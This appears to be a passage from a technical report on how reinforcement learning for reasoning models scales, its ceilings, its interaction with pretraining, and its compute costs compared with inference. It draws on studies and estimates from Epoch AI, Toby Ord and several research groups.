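### Is it a straight line or an S-curve?

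Some plots of RL gains show no ceiling. In an April 2026 post about Muse Spark, Meta reported that the model's success rate on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly.

Results that follow a straight line over a limited range may still be part of an S-curve. In the illustration above, with B at 1, each doubling from 1,250 to 20,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate by 5 to 6 points, so it would be hard to tell the curve from a line over that range. The next two doublings add 3 and 2 points. Meta's line must bend eventually because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but nobody can tell where it will bend from the straight part.

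Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because the compute used per step can change considerably during a run. For example, Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty for long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both the S-curve and the straight line on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They trained the model once on 48,000 math problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both shapes to each run's scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

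Up to step 200, a straight line and a curve that levels off fit the scores about equally well, with R² values that differed by less than 0.04 on each of five benchmarks. After that, the math run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. An earlier plateau doesn't necessarily mean a worse recipe, because at step 200 the run with coding problems was well ahead on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, scoring 46% compared with 33% for the math run.

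The fitted ceilings were often unreliable. For the run with coding problems, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours but 38.0% when they measured it in steps, even though the scores were the same. For the math run, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 100%, with the S-curve's midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away, which means only that the scores had not begun to level off.

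Khatri and colleagues probably found clearer ceilings partly because they trained for longer on the same problems. One pass through their collection took about 1,500 GPU-hours in most runs, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours would cover it about ten times, apart from the problems the recipe dropped. Cheng and colleagues' runs covered their problems fewer than four times. The tests also differed, since Khatri and colleagues used problems from the training collection, while Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks. Extrapolation on those benchmarks worked well for mathematics but less well for coding and planning.

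### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The performance at which RL levels off also depends on what RL does to the model. If it only makes the model more consistent at tasks it could already do occasionally, the abilities acquired before RL limit what RL can achieve. Researchers have tried to find out whether this is the case by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

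RL can raise average pass@N at small N while lowering it at large N. In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model before RL solves the first problem on 5% of attempts and the second on 1%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version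 at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes, since a wrong chain of reasoning can still end in the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading a base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Coding problems showed the same pattern, and they are much harder to solve by luck because a program must pass a set of tests.

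They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's reasoning, though they checked this on only two competition problems. They concluded that RL, as currently practised, makes existing reasoning paths more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

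Even on this view, RL still had much room to improve. Yue and colleagues took the base model's pass@256 as a rough upper limit and compared it with the pass@1 of models trained with six RL algorithms. On their main test set, pass@1 was 42 to 44 percentage points below that limit for every algorithm, so the trained models still couldn't reliably solve many of the problems that the base model solved occasionally.

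ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion after longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with several measures to keep training stable, and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Both results could be right if the outcome depends on the length of training, the tasks and what the base model could already do.

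### RL as a choice among strategies

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation that allows for both results. They propose that a model solves a problem by first selecting a strategy, such as algebra or an exhaustive search, and then carrying it out. RL can improve both stages, but they focus on the first. They mainly find that long RL training removes all but the best-supported strategies and preserves the base model's preferences among those that remain. A strategy is well supported if it works on many training problems that the model represents similarly to the new problem.

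Suppose a base model uses search on 50% of its attempts, algebra on 30% and geometry on 20%, and that training rewards search and algebra equally but never rewards geometry. After RL, geometry disappears and the other two keep their 5-to-3 ratio, so the model uses search 62.5% of the time and algebra 37.5%. If it always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate on a new problem that only algebra can solve rises from 30% to 37.5%. On a problem that only geometry can solve, its success rate falls from 20% to zero, and more attempts won't help.

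The same process can broaden the range of problems a model solves. If the training problems reward only a strategy that the base model uses once in a thousand attempts, RL can make it the usual choice. The base model had a 64% chance of finding the solution within 1,024 attempts (its pass@1024), and the trained model finds it almost every time. Because the base model already used the strategy occasionally, a higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that RL created it.

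To test whether real models change in this way, the team collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL on math problems, and had another language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model's answers used three methods, and all 16 answers after RL used the most common of the three.

But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies could be new, or the base model's sample could have been too small to include them. A strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 72% of the time.

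### A thousand attempts per problem

Cheng and colleagues also gave their models 1,024 attempts at each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems the Qwen model solved before and after RL.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, math RL | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, math RL | Pass@1024, math and code RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73 | 87 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| AIME 2024 | 16 | 33 | 90 | 83 | 87 |
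| AIME 2025 | 12 | 24 | 77 | 83 | 90 |
| CodeContests | 20 | 26 | 63 | 64 | 60 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37 | 46 | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| BoxNet | 4 | 10 | 34 | 51 | 67 |

One-attempt scores rose on all six benchmarks after RL on math problems, but pass@1024 rose on three and fell on three. Several of the pass@1024 differences mean little. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the changes after math RL come from four problems, three of which count as solved because of only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a model that varies its answers will almost certainly hit the right option within 1,024 attempts. The base model's perfect score there is therefore weak evidence of scientific knowledge.

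The gain is much larger on BoxNet, a set of reasoning puzzles. Google's Gemma model also improved on it, with pass@1024 rising from 16% to 30% after math RL even though its one-attempt score fell. The base models rarely solved these puzzles, and ProRL also found its largest gains on tasks where the base model had done poorly, according to Cheng and colleagues.

RL can raise a model's success rate on one problem and reduce it to zero on another, as two programming problems from CodeContests show. The first is to compute the sum of the differences between every pair in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once with a program that sorted the list first. After RL on math and coding problems, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. The second problem is to find the fewest switches needed to turn on a row of lamps.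 The base model never solved it, but the trained model solved it 74 times.

The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at the lamp problem, so its true success rate was probably below 0.3%, compared with about 7% after RL. Sampling can't show whether RL created this ability or amplified a very rare one. The difference hardly matters to most users, because few could generate a thousand programs and find the one that works.

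The dispute also matters little for the measured trend. METR's time horizon depends on how often a model's attempts succeed, so it rises when RL makes a model more reliable, whether or not the model gains new strategies. The dispute matters more for forecasting, because if RL mostly amplifies what a model could already do, future gains will depend more on pretraining and other ways of adding knowledge.

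### Can new tasks raise the ceiling?

Once a model has learned what it can from its training problems, adding harder ones is not enough if it fails every attempt at them. Cai and colleagues tried to make such problems usable by briefly training each model on a teacher model's solutions before continuing with ordinary RL. To choose the problems, they gave the model 256 attempts at each one, repeated this three times, sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed, and selected 20 near the limit of its ability. They did this for three rounds, measuring the model's current limit at the start of each.

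Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RL with a small amount of help from a teacher raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Outside help can therefore raise the limit considerably. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds abilities, but doesn't show that RL can add them alone. A company training the world's best model may have no stronger model to learn from, and would need human experts or some other source of solutions.

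Teaching by example can weaken a model's other skills. Cheng and colleagues also trained their Qwen model on 40,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model. Their model then scored 63% on AIME 2024, compared with 33% after RL on math problems, but it got worse on 10 of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Cai and colleagues used only a few solutions partly to avoid this kind of forgetting.

Training on a greater variety of tasks may help even without a teacher. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 math problems raised the score at step 200 from 33% to 46% on the AIME 2024 math exam and from 25% to 31% on AIME 2025, though the comparison rests on one run of each kind. Khatri and colleagues found no such benefit. Their fitted ceiling on math problems was 0.595 for training on math and coding together and 0.61 for math alone, a difference within their margin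 of error.

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't reliably improve skills outside the training tasks. After RL on math problems, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model did better on 8 of the 14 other benchmarks and worse on 6. In one test, the model had to request five facts about axolotls from a software tool. The base model made the correct request and stopped, but the trained model failed because, after making the same request, it invented more conversation and repeated the request. To prevent such losses, developers may have to train on tasks for many different skills, each with its own way of checking the result.

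Such tasks are harder to supply than ordinary text. A math problem needs only a known answer, while a coding problem needs tests and a safe place to run the program. In fields without automatic checks, developers may need specialists. Meta says it worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data for Muse Spark's answers about health, though it doesn't say how much of that work went into RL.

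RL tasks also lose their value as models improve. With GRPO, a model gets no training signal from a problem it always solves, whereas a page of text can still be useful to a stronger model. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that are hard but still solvable for the model, and finding them takes compute. Cai and colleagues' sorting procedure used 768 attempts per problem in each round, the same number as 48 passes of ordinary training with 16 attempts per problem.

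Training on longer tasks would take more compute, even if the tasks themselves were free. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, one pass through the problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours for roughly 800,000 attempts, or about 7 seconds on one GPU per attempt. If each attempt took 100 times as long, as it might for a task involving many steps and tools, a single pass would take 150,000 GPU-hours, more than their largest run. Khatri and colleagues leave RL on such tasks to future work, so we can't tell from their curves where it would level off.

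## Do later methods depend on earlier ones?

Each RL ceiling in the previous section applies to a single base model. If better base models raise these ceilings, a slowdown in pretraining would also limit the gains from RL. Otherwise, RL alone could sustain progress for a while.

Suppose a weak base model has a time horizon of 10 minutes, a strong one has 40 minutes, and RL raises the weak model's horizon to 30 minutes. If gains add, RL also gives the strong model 20 more minutes, raising its horizon to 60. If gains multiply, RL triples the strong model's horizon to 120 minutes. If the methods are substitutes, meaning they provide much the same improvement, the strong model ends up only slightly above 40 minutes. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to apply the same RL training to base models of different quality.

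If the methods are substitutes, developers can switch to whichever is cheaper, and a stall in pretraining slows progress only a little. If their gains multiply, RL adds the same percentage growth after pretraining stalls, but the growth that came from pretraining is lost. The dependence could also be stronger than multiplication, so that RL improves a better base model by a larger percentage.

Ge and colleagues assume multiplication:

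time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's data using three shapes for the growth of the two abilities. All three versions multiply the abilities, so comparing them can't validate that assumption, which they concede still needs validation.

### Chess models from pretraining to RL

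A proper test needs many pretraining runs, each followed by RL, which would cost far too much with leading language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games, using a 54-billion-token collection from the website Lichess. They then trained the models on examples of reasoning written out as possible continuations of the game. Finally, they applied RL to chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

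The main comparison covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Most RL runs were too short to reach a plateau, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each run instead of an S-curve:

pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

C is the RL compute in arithmetic operations, f is the pass rate after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and g is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A lower pretraining loss raises f, and more pretraining text raises g. According to the fits, pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds nearly 2 percentage points to g, while making the model ten times larger adds about 1 point or less.

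Their fitted curves for pass rates before and after RL allow a rough check on whether gains add or multiply. The table applies the curves to three example losses for puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

| Pretraining loss | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Gain in points | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 | 2.3 |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 | 2.5 |

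The gains in pass rate roughly multiply, because the fourth column more than triples while the ratio in the last column hardly changes. The fourth column would stay constant if the gains added, and it would shrink if the methods were substitutes. In METR's formula, multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor multiplies the *odds* of success on a task. Measured in odds, the chess gains more than multiply, because RL raises the odds 2.5-fold in the top row and 3.7-fold in the bottom row.

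These figures are approximate, especially those for performance before RL, where the fitted curve explains only about 70% of the variation. After a lot of RL, pretraining loss predicts the pass rate much more closely. Scores before RL therefore only partly indicate how good a starting point a base model is.

Shen and colleagues' predictions for runs they had left out of the fit were typically off by about 2 percentage points. The error rose to nearly 5 points when they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models. A developer planning a model larger than any so far would have to extrapolate in the same way.

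Chess may also exaggerate how much RL depends on pretraining, because the pretraining text consists entirely of the game that RL then trains, while a language model's pretraining covers far more than any set of RL tasks. Shen and colleagues partly addressed this by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly web pages about mathematics, and applying RL to 14 versions saved along the way. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. This supports the same pattern in language models, but only for one small model and one subject.

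### Larger models learn faster from RL

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, worked with finished models, so they could vary size but not the amount of pretraining. They applied RL on about 50,000 mathematics problems to seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and tested the models on 500 other problems. They repeated each setup three times. Their formula has two parts:

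log(failure rate) = −k × log(compute) + E

k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, and E sets the starting level for each size. The learning efficiency, k, determines what share of the remaining failures a given increase in RL compute removes. It approaches a limit, K_max, as models get larger, and reaches half that limit at size N₀. In one of the fits to the base models, K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion, which gives these values:

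| Parameters | Learning efficiency, k | Failures removed by ten times more RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| no limit on size | 0.135 | 27% |

RL barely helps the smallest model, so RL seems to need a base model of some minimum quality. Efficiency then rises quickly with model size and begins to level off above 32 billion parameters. At the same RL compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because a smaller model completes more training steps.

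Performance would keep improving even if k stopped rising. Every tenfold increase in RL compute would still remove about a quarter of the remaining failures, and a larger model would still start with fewer failures. The gains from model size and RL compute would then multiply, whereas among the small models the combined gain is larger than the product of the two.

The levelling is uncertain, because the formula has a limit built in and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. The fits for Qwen give values of K_max from 0.128 to 0.163. It is also unclear whether RL has a ceiling. The logarithms of failures and compute follow a straight line, but in an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit the same results well with an S-shaped formula in which some failures always remain.

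The quality of a base model also depends on more than its size. When the team repeated the experiment with four Llama 3 models, the same formula fitted, but with a lower limit. Based on the fitted values, ten times more RL compute removes about 21% of failures for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned to follow instructions and 16% for the comparable 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The gains were mostly in mathematics. Scores on coding and science questions barely moved, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Ge and colleagues' formula has one reasoning factor for a model's whole capability, but these results suggest that each kind of task needs its own factor. That factor may be close to 1 for kinds of task on which developers have done no RL.

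### Can RL find answers that the base model never gives?

RL should depend on pretraining because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. The relevant property of a base model is therefore how often it produces good answers, even when they are rare.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this precise. They compare the model with a target distribution, which can be thought of as an ideal writer of answers:

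Cov_N = chance that (target's probability of an answer) / (model's probability of it) is at least N

The answer in the formula is drawn from the target, so Cov_N is the share of the target's answers that the model gives at most 1/N as often as the target does. Lower values are better.

Pretraining loss can hide this property because it is an average. Suppose each of ten problems has one right answer. Model A gives it 1% of the time on every problem. Model B gives it half the time on nine problems, but on the tenth its probability is about 5 in a billion billion. The two models have the same average loss. B does far better with one attempt per problem, but with 1,000 attempts per problem, A will almost certainly solve all ten and B only nine.

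Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where a developer generates N answers and keeps the best. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also trained small models on a graph puzzle and found that coverage could get worse while the loss was still improving. The chess experiments used one kind of data and one training recipe throughout, so the close link they found between loss and results after RL may depend on that.

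In the chess experiments, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. Shen and colleagues present this as evidence that RL does more than sharpen existing preferences. The result is still consistent with the coverage argument, because a move with a probability of 4% has about a 50% chance of turning up at least once in 16 attempts. RL also strengthened wrong moves on the hard puzzles, which helps explain why the larger models gained little from it when they had 16 attempts per puzzle. In that setting, more pretraining often helped more than RL did.

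A model can sometimes learn by trial and error without first training on human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, through self-play without any human games. A beginner who plays an equally weak opponent still wins sometimes, so the training signal never disappears. But a language model with random weights would practically never write a correct proof, so it would get almost no training signal from its attempts.

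Coverage also changes during training. If a solution needs two unusual steps and the model takes each one 1% of the time, it will find the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts. If easier problems first teach it to take each step half the time, it will succeed in a quarter of its attempts. The base model therefore limits what RL can find at first, but a good sequence of tasks can raise that limit. How far this can go is unknown, which matters a lot to anyone who expects pretraining to stall.

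### What was the step to reasoning models worth?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute ordinary models would have needed to match the first reasoning models. It fitted an S-curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then used the curve to find the compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the reasoning model's likely predecessor.

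For OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, the result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI's overall estimate, which also draws on two mathematics tests and on Anthropic's Claude models, is 10, the same as the saving in its cost example, though the plausible range is from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

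The estimate includes the effect of longer answers. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking suggests that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain was tenfold, each contributed about threefold. This split is rough, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as much text as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Epoch AI also had to guess which base model lay behind each reasoning model. It ignored improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the estimate too low. If newer GPT models did better partly because of better methods, the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute.

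Reasoning raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, and produced essentially no gain on about 10% of them. Gains were large in mathematics but barely visible on a test of creative fiction and on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. How easily answers can be checked explains only part of this variation, since reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers. Benchmark answers tend to be easy to check, so benchmarks probably overstate the gain for work in general.

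An exchange rate of this kind means that a developer can reach a given score with less pretraining and more RL. Each method can still make the other more productive, just as a farmer can replace some land with fertiliser even though fertiliser does more good on a larger farm. Finding out how the methods interact would require measuring the exchange rate for base models of very different quality. If it stayed near 10, reasoning would act like a fixed multiplier on pretraining compute. Epoch AI's usable pairs all start from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were too similar to show a trend.

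### When reasoning models help to train the next base model

Earlier methods can also depend on later ones, because a developer can distil a reasoning model's correct solutions into the next base model. The new model then starts with answers that its predecessor found only through RL.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1 that it had built on the older V2.5. It then used V3 as the base for the released R1. The gap of 6.6 ECI points between V3 and the released R1 therefore probably understates what reasoning training contributed, because V3 already had some of the benefits of that training.

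Feedback might also help explain why Alibaba's non-thinking Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 139.0 on the ECI, almost as high as R1 had six months earlier. But better text or better instruction tuning could have had the same effect, and one documented case at DeepSeek isn't enough to tell how much feedback adds. If it adds a lot, base models will improve faster than expected from their pretraining compute, and comparisons between "base" and "reasoning" models will become less informative.

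### Why credit is hard to assign

Even without feedback, there is no unique way to divide a combined gain. In the chess table, going from the weakest pretraining without RL to the strongest pretraining with RL raises the pass rate from 6% to 43%, or 37 points. If we count pretraining first, it contributes 11 points and RL contributes the other 26. If we count RL first, it contributes 8 points and pretraining contributes 29. RL's share is therefore 71% if we count it second and 21% if we count it first.

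RL ceilings also depend on pretraining. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models, because larger models would have needed about ten times more RL compute to level off. Across ten runs that differed only in the amount of pretraining, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and it was higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. A developer whose RL run has levelled off can therefore reach a higher ceiling by starting a new run from a better base model.

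The highest pass rate that pretraining can reach also depends on how much RL follows it. Shen and colleagues estimate that even perfect pretraining would leave a loss of 0.41 on human chess games. Extending their curves to that loss, well beyond the measured models, gives a pass rate of about 25% before RL and 68% after 10²⁰ operations of RL.

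## What happens once reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute?

Better pretraining makes RL more productive, but the two compete for the same chips. Labs could scale up RL with few extra chips only while it used a small share of the total. In 2025, both Epoch AI and Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that this period was nearly over and that progress might slow afterwards.

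### A small starting base

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. A chart from the launch shows that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which almost certainly refers to RL compute. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI worked out how long developers could keep this up. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, while the total training compute of leading models was growing only about fourfold a year.

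When RL would catch up depends on how far behind it started. OpenAI had published no absolute figures, so Josh You looked at developers that had disclosed more.

| Model | RL compute (operations) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

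Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning written by other companies' models, so R1 is probably a better guide to o1 than their models are. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations. At these growth rates, RL would catch up in about ten months if o3's RL used a hundredth as many operations, and in about 15 months if it used a thousandth. You's estimate was "perhaps within a year".

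Once RL takes a large share of training compute, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four. Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might then slow down too, but he was tentative about this. A shortage of suitable problems could stall RL before compute growth slows, and progress could continue afterward if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains so far.

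### What each tenfold increase costs

The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows how the price of more RL changes.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Effect of ten times more RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2 times |

In the top row, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by 9%. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly 10.

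Counting operations understates the cost of RL because chips run less efficiently when generating attempts, which takes up much of an RL run. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that RL runs at 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining at 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an RL operation takes twice as much chip time as a pretraining operation. A developer that splits its operations equally between the two would then spend two thirds of its chip time on RL. Increasing its RL tenfold would multiply its total training cost by 7, rather than the 5.5 calculated from operation counts.

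Pretraining a larger model makes RL's share of training compute small again. If pretraining compute grows tenfold and RL compute stays the same, RL drops from half of the total to 9%, and the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by only 1.8. But the two increases together multiply the original total by ten, which again takes about 20 months if total compute grows fourfold a year.

### Does RL mainly pay by making longer answers useful?

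Ord's argument begins with an estimate of how much RL had improved models so far. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers and used the plot to estimate what it would score if its answers were as long as the older model's. He credited the difference between that score and the older model's to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

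| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI's split is roughly equal, but Ord attributes more to length because he adjusted for the longer answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote even with extended thinking turned off.

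The split has the same problem as dividing credit between pretraining and RL. On MATH level 5, the reasoning model made good use of answers up to 30 times as long, and Ord says RL taught it to do so. Without RL, much of the gain in the second column would presumably disappear. His figures do support the narrower point that someone who wouldn't pay for long answers got only a small part of the improvement on two of the three benchmarks.

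RL can also have the opposite effect. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes RL on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained model's accuracy on AIME problems was 41 percentage points higher than the base model's, but when both could write up to 64,000 tokens, it was 22 points lower. Some of the gain at the 8,000-token limit probably came from learning to finish in time, since answers to hard problems often ran into the limit. Training on easier problems preserved the model's ability to benefit from more tokens. So the balance Ord found at Anthropic depends on how a developer sets up its training.

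### How much RL is worth how much thinking?

The central estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition against compute, on a logarithmic axis that spans a factor of 100. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord concludes from these charts that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

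Ord's figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times more RL. A chart from o3's launch shows scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, and at that rate the same gain would take about 7,400 times more. Both estimates are close to Ord's in order of magnitude. His rule of thumb is that ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference.

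Two comparisons between models fit Ord's rule. OpenAI's o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the inference compute, after ten times as much RL. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a coding benchmark and on GPQA Diamond. The second comparison is a weak check because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 received, and Ord assumes another tenfold increase. The models also differed in other ways, and if better data or algorithms produced part of the saving, the extra RL compute helped even less than the rule implies.

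The inference half of the estimate has broader support than the RL half. Ord found a similar rise from 20% to 80% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and with several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The RL half depends only on OpenAI's results on one kind of mathematics test, and as far as Ord knows, the company hasn't released RL curves for other benchmarks.

Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, objects that Ord had to read slopes off a few points on charts without numbered axes. Ord had found a later version of the o1 charts that marks relative compute and confirms the factor of 100, which weakens the objection about the axes, but the small number of points remains a problem.

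Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. It cites a study of RL scaling in which one recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI doubled the slope in Ord's charts, 100 times more RL compute would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference compute. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that slopes can differ this much. But Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost, and considers it likely that recipes have improved since.

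The return on RL also depends on the base model. In the chess and Qwen experiments, better or larger base models gained more from the same increase in RL. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If so, Ord measured the return on RL for only one base model, which was already ageing.

An exchange rate between RL and inference is also meaningless for tasks that a model can't do however long it thinks. In the forum discussion of Ord's essay, *How well does RL scale?*, a commenter asked whether xAI could match Grok 4's performance by letting its pretrained version think 100 times longer. Ord replied that RL does make longer reasoning useful, but his point was that users must then pay for that reasoning. Epoch AI agrees with him about tasks that a model can already solve by thinking longer, where more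 inference often costs less than more RL. It adds that RL has also let models solve tasks that no amount of inference could have solved before, including many of METR's.

### A million times more RL

Ord then converts his estimate into generations of GPT. Up to GPT-4, each new generation used 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He cites two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it needs six, a millionfold increase in RL compute, to match one generation.

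| Method | Increase needed for a gain like one GPT generation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times |
| Inference | 1,000 times |
| RL | 1,000,000 times |

Ord estimates that by late 2025, developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by almost as much. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that for such an increase it would have to replace each GPU with five data centres that each hold 200,000 GPUs.

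This conclusion is much less certain than the comparison between RL and inference, because it depends on multiplying two exponents. The million is 100 raised to the third power, where 3 is the 1.5 from the earlier estimates times Ord's own factor of 2. A commenter in the forum discussion guessed a power between 1.5 and 2, which gives an increase of only 1,000 to 10,000 times. Doubling the slope of RL, as in Epoch AI's example, would also lower the figure to 1,000. Even so, if RL compute grew fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase would take five years, so RL compute alone would be a slow route to another such gain.

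Another suggestion from the discussion was that longer answers could explain the poor slope. R1's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. That would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. Ord thought this could account for a good part of the effect, though he said he wasn't sure the calculation was right. If it is, a developer could improve the slope by limiting answer length, for example by penalising long reasoning as Meta did in Muse Spark.

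### Why gains from inference cost money at every use

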